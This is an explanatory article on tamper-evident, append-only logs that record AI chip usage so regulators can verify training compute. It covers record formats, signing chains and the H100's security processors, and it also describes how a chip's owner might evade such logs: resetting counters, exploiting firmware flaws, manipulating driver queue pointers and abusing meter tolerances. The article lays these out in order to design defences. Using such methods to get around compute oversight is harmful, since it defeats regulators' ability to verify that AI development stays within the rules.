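# Tamper-evident, append-only logs of AI chip usage

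## What a chip usage log is and who might falsify it

A tamper-evident, append-only log of AI chip usage is a record that a chip keeps of its own computing work. Append-only means that new entries go at the end and old ones stay as they are. Tamper-evident means that an outsider who checks the log can detect alterations, although somebody can still make them. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work today keep no such log. Researchers have proposed it as a way for a regulator, an inspector or a treaty partner (the verifier) to check what the party that holds and runs the chips (the owner) has done with them.

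The demand for chip usage logs comes from rules about computing power. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic additions and multiplications. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such thresholds rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking them. A usage log would provide one. An entry might record how many operations a given chip performed between two and three o'clock on a given day, and how much data it exchanged with neighbouring chips.

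### From weight snapshots to months of logs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early, detailed design for such a log. During training, each chip's memory holds a slice of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level code built into the device) would briefly freeze the chip, copy that slice to the host computer, and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint. The owner would store the bulky copy. The firmware would either save the hash in on-chip memory that only it can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip could not resume work until the server acknowledged receipt. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.

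An inspector who later finds a hash on the chip can demand the matching weights and a transcript of the training run (data, settings, intermediate versions) that would have produced them. The inspector also checks the chip's serial number and looks for signs of physical tampering.

Inspecting a random sample of chips can be enough to catch a violation. Suppose a rule limits a run to about 10²⁵ operations and an owner of 100,000 chips uses twice that many. The excess alone would keep 314 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips busy for a year, or 0.314% of the owner's stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that worked through a 30-day window holds at least one with probability 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. One randomly chosen chip therefore yields evidence with a probability of about 0.003, and *s* inspections all miss with probability (1 − 0.003)ˢ. Shavit calculates that a 90%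 chance of catching the run requires 771 inspections a year. If the limit were at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the same owner's chips would need about 24,300 inspections a year.

Shavit acknowledges that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and that the firmware cannot easily tell which job is which, so some chips would need an exemption. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner submits for monitoring.

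Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), make the log part of a larger design. A small auditable processor would monitor the AI chip and check its activity against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that shows or responds to physical tampering. Their requirements for the processor include enough non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) to hold months of logs locally, and some *secure* non-volatile memory to detect changes to the rest. Most of the log can therefore sit in storage that is not fully trusted, as long as a few protected bytes can reveal a substitution. Petrie and Aarne also suggest leaving the logs on site unless an incident calls for them, somewhat like an aircraft's black box, or releasing them to regulators after a delay, so that developers worry less about leaking current secrets.

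### Where things stand in late 2026

Tamper-evident usage logs do not exist in products. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed logging, and that the server's own administrator-level software (the privileged host) can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. Ansari lists operations, instructions, memory accesses, link bandwidth and power among the things an H100 already counts, but engineers built these counters for debugging. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips carry the feature.

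Monfared and colleagues try to detect GPU activity without trusted hardware. A remote challenger sends the GPU puzzles that take a known amount of computation or memory and times the answers, since a chip busy with something else should answer late. They present the results as heuristic indicators of activity, not proof. Such a method also measures activity only while the challenges are running, so it can't reconstruct what a chip did earlier.

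The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers introduced in May 2025, concerns where chips are rather than how they are used. It would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect diversion to prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would accept site inspections, company declarations or a signal from the chip itself. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review.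 Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The licence would give a chip permission to operate, but it would not be a record of the chip's use.

In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two companion bills to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package. The companion bills cover congressional review of export rules and allied sales of chipmaking equipment, so they don't address chip usage either.

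Nvidia's own scheme has the same focus. On 30 November the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia first offered the tool to customers for monitoring the performance of their own chips, so some usage data may well pass through it, but a tool that helps customers run their chips is still far from providing evidence against them.

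### The parts a sealed log needs

A chip that writes one 200-byte record every hour for five years produces 24 × 365 × 5 = 43,800 records, or 8.76 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Storing them costs next to nothing, but the chip's owner supplies the storage and could try to falsify the records.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. If the owner changes a single digit in record 20,000, the record's hash is completely different, and a verifier who kept the old hash can detect the change. With the right arrangement, one 32-byte value, the log head, can commit to all 43,800 records.

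A bare hash doesn't show who computed it, so an owner who rewrites a record can hash the new version. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can compute the right tag. But checking a tag requires the same key, so a verifier who can check the chip's records could also forge them.

A digital signature removes that problem by using two keys. The chip signs with a private key that stays inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Two treaty partners who distrust each other can therefore check the same record.

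Firmware is code that runs on the device's own processors, beneath the operating system and drivers that the owner installs. Many devices load only firmware signed by the manufacturer, a feature called Secure Boot. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory so that the device will not load an older release that had a known flaw or lacked logging.

The root of trust is the small, isolated part of a chip that starts first, checks the firmware and protects the signing keys. It is valuable partly because a small circuit is easier to examine than a whole GPU. Outsiders can examine open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

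A fuse is a bit on the chip that the manufacturer or the chip itself can set once and never clear. Some chips use antifuses, which begin as open circuits that a high voltage turns into permanent connections. Either type suits data that must survive every reset, such as the device's identity or the oldest firmware version it may load.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or state. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the chip includes it in what it signs, so the owner can't reuse an old statement. Google already checks chips in its data centres remotely in broadly this way, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Attestation describes the chip only at the moment of signing, so a verifier who wants to know what the chip did earlier also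 needs a log.

### An owner who holds everything

The attacker may be the chip's owner, who, unlike most attackers in computer security, does not have to break in. The owner runs the host computer that sends the chip its work and relays its messages, and can cut the power halfway through a write, replace the disk with an older copy, block the network at critical times, or take the server to a laboratory. Shavit accepts the common view among hardware specialists that unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks, but argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways a later inspection would find, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

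Tamper evidence deters only owners who mind being caught. Shavit models the owner as a "covert adversary", someone who may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if they can still appear compliant. Petrie and Aarne put both companies under domestic law and states under a treaty in this class, and the two differ mainly in resources. A company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it would confine the plot to a few trusted employees. It would prefer a firmware flaw that it could pass off as an accident, or tampering with a handful of chips that it could report as lost. Corporate plots can be larger, though. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to cheat their tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists. It may also help design or manufacture the protective hardware, and could leave in it a weakness to a particular laser attack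 that only its own engineers know about.

Tamper evidence doesn't deter an openly defiant owner. A country that has decided to break its treaty doesn't care what the inspectors find, and it can set thousands of experts to work on the chips. For that case, Petrie and Aarne ask for an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before anyone can get around the controls. With a log alone, only the records that the verifier collected before the break keep their value.

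How much protection a chip needs depends a good deal on how many chips an attacker must compromise. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to crack only one, whereas an owner who wants to hide a large training run has to falsify the logs of every chip in it that an inspector might pick. Physical attacks that take days per chip are hard to carry out at that scale, but a firmware flaw that works on every chip would remove this obstacle. Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance of the sort nuclear inspectors use, rather than wait for an unbreakable chip. That seems right for owners hiding training runs, provided the inspections happen.

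In the proposals, the verifier has a list of the chips the owner possesses, which it builds by following the supply chain from the few factories that make them, and it has the right to inspect a random sample. It also has each chip's public key, normally from the manufacturer, and knows which firmware versions are acceptable. It picks its own nonces and keeps its own clock. It doesn't see the owner's data or models, and it may have no live connection to the chip, since some data centres cut themselves off from outside networks for security.

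The weakest item in that list is probably trust in the manufacturer, who writes the firmware and installs or certifies the keys. Shavit raises the possibility that a chipmaker and an owner collude on firmware with a hidden way to turn logging off. This may be a remote worry for a regulator checking a domestic company, but it is a central one when a government is checking another that has its own chip industry.

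### Honest until when?

Secure logging is much older than AI governance, and its classical form deals with an easier situation. A company's server records who logged in and what they did, and it can be trusted until an intruder breaks in and wants to erase the traces. The cryptographers John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier designed a log for this case in the 1990s. The server computes a message authentication code (MAC) on each record as it writes it, then runs the key through a one-way function to get the next key and discards the old one. An intruder who finds the current key can't work out the earlier ones, a property called forward security.

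Kelsey himself wrote on a cryptography mailing list in July 2006 that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in a reply by Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

If an intruder takes over an honest server after hour 30,000, the first 30,000 hourly records remain good evidence and the last 13,800 are worthless. If the owner controls the logging machine and intends to cheat from the start, none of the records are good evidence, however strong the cryptography, because the owner can write false entries and authenticate them properly.

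The honest machine that a chip usage log depends on therefore has to be in the owner's building but outside the owner's control. The server, drivers and disk can't fill this role, which leaves the root of trust and the firmware it has checked. The manufacturer builds both, and the owner cannot reprogram them if the protections hold. Kelsey's condition also applies to whatever supplies data to the signer. On today's GPUs, a privileged host can reset or forge the counters, so a validly signed entry could contain a false number.

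## What each record contains: running totals or itemized events

A chip can report its work as a running total, one signed number that only rises, like a car's odometer. Or it can keep an itemized log with a separate entry for each job, hour or program it runs. A total is tiny and hard to lose, but it gives a verifier little detail. An itemized log can show when the chip worked and on what, but the record is incomplete if any entry is missing.

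### What two totals prove

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and signs its total at the end of every hour. After one year the total is 1.2 × 10²² operations, and after two years it is 3.4 × 10²². The verifier checks both signatures and subtracts:

3.4 × 10²² − 1.2 × 10²² = 2.2 × 10²² operations

The subtraction would still work if a disk crash destroyed all 8,759 hourly records in between, or if the owner deleted them on purpose.

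At full speed the chip could have done 3.15 × 10²² operations that year, so it was about 70% busy. The verifier can't tell whether it answered chatbot queries at 70% load all year or trained a model at full speed for 255 days and then sat idle, because both would produce this difference.

This is a serious gap because rules such as the AI Act's threshold apply to models, not to chips. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre runs finished models for users and 20% does training, when the whole site is working on one large training run, and the totals are the same either way. They also point out that an owner could describe one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

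Totals can still show that no run on a small owner's chips reached the threshold within a given year, if the yearly differences for all those chips add up to less than 10²⁵ operations. But an owner of 100,000 chips could reach the threshold with a tiny fraction of them, so that owner's totals alone would prove almost nothing about any particular model.

The unit also affects what a total proves. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a meter that counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Under this scheme, called offline licensing, a regulator signs a licence for a number of cycles, and the chip stops when it has used them up. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time in use, which is simple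 to regulate. In a usage log, a cycle count would give only an upper limit on the operations performed, since the clock keeps ticking while the chip waits for data.

In Petrie's design, the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so the owner loses some computing time but the control isn't weakened. If a chip lost its usage total at power-off, however, a dishonest owner could erase its history by unplugging it. The chip must therefore either carry the total across restarts in protected state or start again from zero under a new power-session identifier. Signing a stored total isn't enough to protect it, because the owner could put back an older copy with a valid signature, as Petrie notes about licence records. With separate sessions, the verifier adds up the last total from each one, and the sum omits any session whose records have all disappeared.

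### The fields, and what each one prevents

The running example allows 200 bytes for each hourly record. This layout would use 148 of them:

| Field | Bytes | What the owner could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 8 | Present an idle chip's record as a busy chip's |
| Sequence number | 8 | Remove a record from the middle without leaving a visible gap |
| Power-session identifier | 16 | Pass off a total that restarted from zero as a continuous one |
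| Total so far | 12 | Delete an entry and hide how much work it covered |
| Time | 8 | Move work from one period to another |
| Hash of the previous record | 32 | Replace an old record without disturbing the later ones |
| Signature | 64 | Write any record at all |

The sizes of the session identifier and the total come from a format that Petrie and Aarne sketch for counting operations. The total needs more than 8 bytes because an 8-byte counter would overflow after about five hours at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Its 12 bytes can hold about 500,000 times as many operations as this chip could do in five years.

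A log that keeps only a running total can leave out the sequence number and the previous hash, which shortens the record to 108 bytes. The chip can also overwrite the old record each time, because the newest total includes all the earlier ones. An itemized log needs every field, because its value depends on all the entries being present and in order. The remaining 52 bytes could hold the firmware version, the amount of data exchanged with neighbouring chips and a description of the work.

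Describing the work is the hard part. An entry for each job would be the most useful to a regulator, but the job's name and purpose come from the owner's software. If the host labels a training run "weather forecast", the chip can sign that label but can't check it. A kernel is a program that the host sends to the chip, such as one that multiplies two matrices. An entry for each kernel is harder to fake because the chip has to receive the kernel to run it. Hourly entries avoid the labelling problem because they record only how much work the chip did, but the verifier then has to guess what the work was for.

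### From nine megabytes to terabytes

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that about 1 kilobyte is enough to describe each one. At 10 kilobytes a second, a chip's complete log would take up about 1.6 terabytes over five years, or 180,000 times as much as the 8.76 megabytes of hourly records.

A 1.6-terabyte log fits on one ordinary solid-state drive, so storage for a single chip isn't much of an obstacle. But the estimate could easily be too low, because many kernels finish in far less than a tenth of a second. At 1,000 kernels a second, the log would reach 158 terabytes.

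Large clusters are harder to log. To reconstruct a training run, a verifier needs the kernels from every chip that took part, and 100,000 chips would produce 1 gigabyte of records each second. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a million chips would produce 10 gigabytes a second, more than a solid-state drive can write, so no single device could keep a copy of the whole log. They suggest checking the records in a distributed way, for example each time the developer saves the model's weights.

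A detailed log also reveals more about the owner's work, and even the length of an entry can reveal information. Kao (2026) notes in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that in medical records, an unusually large entry may indicate a scan or a long clinical note. On an AI chip, a long kernel description might reveal an unusual model design. Kao, who works for a company that builds AI systems for regulated industries, proposes records with a fixed number of fields, each a fixed-length hash, followed by a signature.

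Kao proves that to make one such record fit two different events, a forger must find two inputs with the same hash. The proof requires that any two different events be encoded differently in at least one field, so that they never produce the same string of bytes. For a chip log, the simplest way to ensure this is to give every number a fixed width.

When a log hashes every field, however, a verifier who receives only the hashes can't read the event from them, and in Kao's scheme needs the original event to check a record. If the owner has lost the event, or claims to have, the record proves little more than that something happened. A usage log should therefore keep the running total in plain numbers, so the verifier can still subtract one total from another.

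### Itemized records that carry a total

The two designs are easy to combine. Every hour, the chip writes a record with that hour's operations and the running total. The record can also include a 32-byte hash of the detailed kernel list, which would contain 36,000 entries and take up 36 megabytes under Petrie and Aarne's estimate. The hash fits in the spare 52 bytes, so the signed record stays at 200 bytes. The owner can keep the detailed list on an ordinary disk.

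Here are four consecutive records from such a log, with quantities in units of 10¹⁸ operations. An hour at top speed is 3.6 units.

| Record | Work in this hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 3.0 | 1,503.0 |
| 502 | 1.2 | 1,504.2 |
| 503 | 3.6 | 1,507.8 |
| 504 | 0.4 | 1,508.2 |

Suppose the owner deletes record 503. The total rises by 4.0 units between records 502 and 504, but record 504 lists only 0.4 units of work, so the missing record must have covered 3.6 units, a full hour at top speed. Without the totals, the verifier would see only that the sequence jumps from 502 to 504, and the owner could claim the chip had been idle.

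If the chip had been idle in hour 503, deleting that hour's record would leave no gap in the totals, and only the missing sequence number would reveal the deletion. The totals also expose omissions from the itemized list. If an owner hands over 34,000 of an hour's 36,000 kernel entries, the operations in those entries will add up to less than the hour's total, provided each entry includes an operation count.

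Disks fail, so a regulator may want to forgive small gaps, and can use the totals to measure them. An hour missing from one chip's log accounts for less than a millionth of 10²⁵ operations. But 28 missing hours on each of 100,000 chips would be enough to hide an entire run of that size, so any allowance should be a single limit on the combined gaps across all of an owner's chips.

Some omissions don't show up in the totals. If the owner cuts off the most recent records, there is no later total to reveal the loss, and work that the meter never counted doesn't appear anywhere. The owner can also account for every operation and still lie about its purpose. In the 80/20 example, false labels would still add up to the correct total.

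### Adding up work across chips

To check a rule about one model, a verifier would ideally have the combined total for all the chips that contributed to it. Petrie and Aarne show with a small example that passing a total from chip to chip doesn't work, because it can count the same operations twice. Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations.

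Their solution is to itemize the total by source. Each chip keeps a list of session identifiers with the highest operation count it has seen for each, and sends the list with any data that goes to another chip. The receiving chip adds any sources missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. At 28 bytes per source, a list of a million sources takes about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes these chips typically exchange.

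Data from outside the cluster gets its own entry with a hash and a size. Otherwise an owner could feed in the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data, and the earlier run's operations would not be counted. An auditor who has inspected the data can later confirm that its hash matches the one in the log.

The list keeps the main advantage of a running total, because each new count replaces all the older ones and lost intermediate copies don't matter. It also partly shows what the work was for, since it links operations to a particular output. But it can miss work that never led to a message, such as failed attempts at generating training examples, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

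### Meters that already exist

The nearest commercial precedent for a signed usage record is Intel On Demand, formerly Software Defined Silicon, which lets customers unlock extra features on Xeon server CPUs by installing a licence. Some licences are metered, and the processor reports usage in a meter certificate. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the operating system can read this certificate through a read-only file, and a separate state certificate lists the installed licences.

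Intel (2022) documents the meter certificate byte by byte. It contains the processor's 8-byte inventory number, a master counter that rises while the processor is powered up, and a 4-byte counter for each metered feature. All counters use the same unit, one second by default. If a verifier reads the certificate twice, 90 days apart, and the master counter has risen by 5,184,000 and a feature's counter by 1,296,000, then at the default unit the processor was on for 60 days and the meter recorded 15 days for that feature. Like any running totals, the counters don't show when those 15 days occurred.

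The certificate has no calendar time, session identifier or hash of an earlier certificate. Its 4-byte "signature" field contains only the letters MTDB, which mark the type of data. The cryptographic signature comes from a separate attestation service, which may not be enabled on every processor. On request, the hardware can sign a hash of the memory region that stores the certificate. A verifier who receives only the certificate file from the owner has no proof that the numbers came from the processor.

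The attestable certificate can also be out of date, because it updates only every 8 hours, according to Box (2024) in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, a set of changes to Intel's Linux driver. Box adds a second file with the current values, which he calls an "untested snapshot". An owner who shows a verifier these newer numbers therefore lacks the evidence that backs the certificate. The slow schedule is plausibly meant to limit wear, since Intel's hardware also reports when its permanent memory has used up 50, 75 and 90% of its permitted updates. Updating every 8 hours takes 5,475 writes in five years, compared with 43,800 for an hourly log.

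Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a simpler meter. Each board has a small permanent store called the InfoROM, which holds several data objects, including a "black box" called BBX. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), which covers its GPU management library, lists one value in the black box's time record, the total number of seconds the GPU has had its driver loaded. Nvidia's *Change Log* for the library mentions a function that returns the time and duration of the latest transfer of the black box to the InfoROM, which suggests that the GPU saves it there only from time to time.

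A GPU that trains a model all day and one that sits idle with its driver loaded each add 86,400 seconds to the time record. The documented record also has no signature, so a verifier would have to trust the owner's software to report the number unchanged.

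## From performance counter to signed record

Record 501 in the example log states that the chip did 3.0 × 10¹⁸ operations in one hour. That figure starts in a hardware counter beside the compute units. An internal bus, the wiring between the blocks of the chip, carries it to a management microcontroller, a small processor that runs housekeeping firmware. The microcontroller builds the record and hands it to the root of trust, where a signing engine adds the signature. The driver on the host computer then collects the record and writes it to storage. The owner can try something at every stage:

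| Stage | What the owner could try | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Reset it, or stop it during secret work | A register that the host cannot write to |
| Internal bus | Replace a reading or repeat an old one | Numbered messages with an authentication code |
| Management microcontroller | Load firmware that under-reports, or delay the reading | Signed firmware, isolated from the driver, with its own timer |
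| Signing engine | Feed it an invented value | Accepting values only from the metering firmware |
| Host driver | Alter, delay or drop the record | Signing before the record leaves the chip |
| Storage | Delete or replace records | Hash links and protected state |

The signature stops the driver from altering a record, but the owner can still withhold or delete it. Everything before the signature depends on the chip's internal design.

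### Who can reach the counter

A GPU's control registers are small storage cells that hold settings and readings. The host reaches them over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer and its add-in cards, as if they were ordinary memory addresses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) examined this access on Nvidia's H100. In the chip's ordinary mode, host administrators can freely read and change the registers.

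The H100 also has a confidential computing mode, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the server. In this mode, a firewall on the chip hides most registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, which left 1,042 locations exposed. Nvidia has not published what most of these locations do. The scan tested only reads, but a usage counter mainly needs protection against writes.

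Technicians can also access a server remotely through its baseboard management controller, a separate small computer that works even when the main processor is off. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper on the H100's generation (Hopper) and its successor (Blackwell), lists GPU performance counters and firmware updates among the things the controller can normally reach. Confidential mode limits the controller to basic health data and disables a debugging port called JTAG.

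The same mode also disables the performance counters, which is a problem for a usage log. Nvidia disabled them because an attacker could use the readings to infer what a customer's program is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but leaves the counters available. The white paper does not make clear whether the counters stop in full confidential mode or whether the chip only blocks access to them. If they keep running, new firmware could perhaps read them internally and release only an hourly total, which would reveal far less than detailed readings.

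The owner can also turn confidential mode off. The setting is stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. A usage counter would therefore need to be protected in every mode, or the owner could do the secret work with confidential mode off.

### The processors a verifier would have to trust

Gu and colleagues identify these security processors on or beside the H100:

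- The CEC1736, a separate chip made by Microchip, serves as an external root of trust on boards that have it. It checks the firmware of the next processor in the chain.
- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early inside the GPU. Its permanent boot code also checks its firmware, and it then checks the firmware for the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip's resources and takes commands from Nvidia's driver.
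- The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts incoming data and, according to Nvidia's patents, produces the attestation report.

The GPU also has copy engines, which move data and can encrypt it. A log of operations doesn't depend on them, so a verifier could leave them out.

The GSP is the obvious place to read the counter and build the record. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of it as having "full access to everything in the GPU". Nvidia bundles the GSP's firmware with the driver, so the firmware comes from the owner's computer. The driver places it in ordinary memory and sends the FSP its address, hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the first part and checks its signature, and that part then loads and checks the rest. Edited firmware won't start, but rollback protection has to keep out older signed releases.

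Signed firmware can still contain mistakes. Gu and colleagues extracted the codes for 1,588 commands from Nvidia's developer software to decode the traffic between the driver and the GSP. A flaw in how the GSP handles any command it receives might let the owner take over the processor that does the metering. Isolating the metering code, ideally on a processor that accepts no commands from the driver, would leave the owner far fewer places to look for such a flaw. SEC2 isn't ideal for this because it accepts work from both the operating system's drivers and the driver that serves ordinary GPU programs.

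How these processors pass messages to each other is largely unknown outside Nvidia. The firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues could not observe this directly and instead intercepted traffic on the host side and compared it with patents. It is also unclear which processor produces attestation reports. The patents assign the job to SEC2, but a talk by Nvidia staff assigned it to the FSP. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to a cloud customer, who has to trust both processors anyway. But an inspector auditing the code that signs usage records would need to know which processor runs it.

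### An owner who is also the customer

Confidential computing protects a customer from a hostile host. The customer's work runs in a virtual machine whose memory is encrypted so that the host can't read it. The Nvidia driver in that machine and the GPU agree on a secret, then use it to derive the keys that protect their traffic. A company that trains models in its own data centre is both customer and host. It controls the driver's end of the encrypted link, so the link can't stop it from altering a usage figure. The chip therefore has to sign the figure with a key that the driver never receives.

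The link is vulnerable even to an outside attacker. The driver and the GSP exchange encrypted commands through queues in shared memory, but the queues' housekeeping data, including the pointers to the next item to read or write, is left readable. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker on the host could change these pointers to repeat, reorder or omit commands. If the chip produced a usage record only when the driver asked for one, the owner could prevent the request from arriving. The metering firmware should therefore start each record from its own timer. Petrie similarly suggests tying licence checks to operations that the chip has to perform often and that are hard to disable.

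Confidential computing also leaves denial of service out of its threat model, since nobody can stop a server's operator from unplugging it. An outage inconveniences a cloud customer but doesn't expose their data. With a usage log, however, the chip's owner benefits from stopping the chip's reports at the right moment, so a verifier's threat model has to include denial of service.

### What the attestation report covers

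The H100's attestation report contains 64 measurements, each a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. The report also gives the driver and firmware versions. The verifier compares the measurements with the expected values that Nvidia publishes for each release.

Gu and colleagues list no usage figure among the contents. A usage total wouldn't fit the scheme anyway, because it differs between chips and changes every hour, so it has no expected value. It would need its own field, in plain numbers. Monfared and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about confidential mode, which they think offers basic protection for telemetry but no guaranteed accounting of resources.

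The report could still support a usage log indirectly. If Nvidia released firmware that kept such a log, a report would show that the chip was running that firmware when it signed the report. Proving what it ran before then takes measured boot, which keeps a history of the code a device loads. The GPU derives its attestation key by mixing a factory-installed secret with hashes of certain firmware, so new versions of that firmware produce a new key. If the attestation key signed the usage records, the verifier would need a certificate for each key.

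To check the key, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root. The GPU provides two of them and the driver the other three, including the root. Nvidia's checking procedure replaces that root with a local copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. A verifier who is checking the driver's owner should get that copy from a source the owner doesn't control.

### A valid signature on a wrong number

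Suppose the owner finds a flaw that makes the counter reading for hour 501 arrive as 1.0 instead of 3.0 (in units of 10¹⁸ operations). The total after record 500 was 1,500.0, so the microcontroller sends 1,501.0 to the signing engine instead of the true total, 1,503.0. The signature on record 501 is still valid because the engine signed exactly the bytes it received.

The later records don't expose the error. Record 502 adds 1.2 and shows a total of 1,502.2, and record 504 ends at 1,506.2, but the true total is 1,508.2. Every hourly figure matches the rise in the total, no sequence number is missing, and the hashes link up, because the chip computed the figures and hashes from the wrong reading. The signature proves that the signing block received the value while it held the key. Whether the value matches the work done depends on everything between the compute units and that block.

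Authenticating messages on the internal bus would shorten the part of the path that the verifier has to trust. The counter block could attach a message authentication code and a sequence number to each reading, as the H100 already does with encrypted data that crosses PCIe. Substituted or replayed readings would then fail the check. But this protects readings only in transit, so if the owner tampers with the counter's input wires, the counter will authenticate a reading that is already too low.

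### Comparing independent meters

To detect tampering with the signal wires, Petrie proposes taking several readings and checking that they agree. For instance, an AI chip probably has several hardware clocks, and an attacker who slows one would have to slow the others to match. Petrie and Aarne suggest power consumption as another cross-check, since it is hard to falsify without physical changes to the hardware. The chip's owner can make such changes, so the power sensor belongs inside the tamper-evident enclosure.

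The meters help only if their readings travel by separate paths. If one compromised microcontroller reads two counters, its firmware can report matching false values for both. Petrie and Aarne propose having three checking processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions, compare results and settle any disagreement by vote. They acknowledge that one compromised processor might be able to sabotage the chip's normal use.

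Different kinds of meter will never agree exactly. Power depends on temperature and on the type of work, so the chip has to tolerate some mismatch. With a 5% tolerance, an owner could under-count the work of 100,000 chips running at full speed by 5% and hide about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year, nearly 16 times the AI Act's threshold. To catch this, the verifier would have to compare readings across the whole fleet. Honest errors should fall in both directions, so power readings that were high relative to the counters on every chip would be suspicious.

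Petrie argues that when the meters disagree, the chip must impose a destructive penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the current licence. Otherwise an attacker could keep trying until the readings happened to match. This penalty is tolerable in a licensing scheme because an honest owner whose sensor broke can ask the regulator for a new licence.

A usage log has no allowance to cancel, so the chip would need another response when it detects a mismatch. It could stop working until an inspector visits, but a faulty sensor might then idle an expensive machine in the middle of a training run. A milder option would be to sign a record that reports the mismatch and count the hour at the chip's top speed, which is 3.6 units in the example. A detected mismatch would then never lower the owner's recorded usage below the true amount. Repeated mismatches would also give an inspector a reason to choose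 that chip for inspection.

### An Interlock outside the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design can avoid relying on most of Nvidia's closed processors by putting a component called an Interlock on the path that data and instructions take into the accelerator. The auditable checking processor has direct access to this traffic and treats the accelerator as a black box. The Interlock could be a block on the accelerator's own die, a small neighbouring chip, part of the memory, or a separate device on the network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes network cards and switches among the possible locations for governance functions.

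The network card is the most practical place for a design that has to work with existing chips. It already handles traffic between servers and often has its own processor and encryption hardware. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that changes built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to reach most of the chips used for leading models.

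The Interlocks would encrypt the traffic between accelerators. Before a job starts, the owner would declare which devices will communicate, and each Interlock would create a session key and send it only to the approved receivers. An accelerator outside the declared group couldn't read the data, so the owner couldn't secretly add machines to the job by rerouting cables. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic would take computing effort equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. The figure is about 3% for NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between GPUs, and 11% for the accelerator's main memory.

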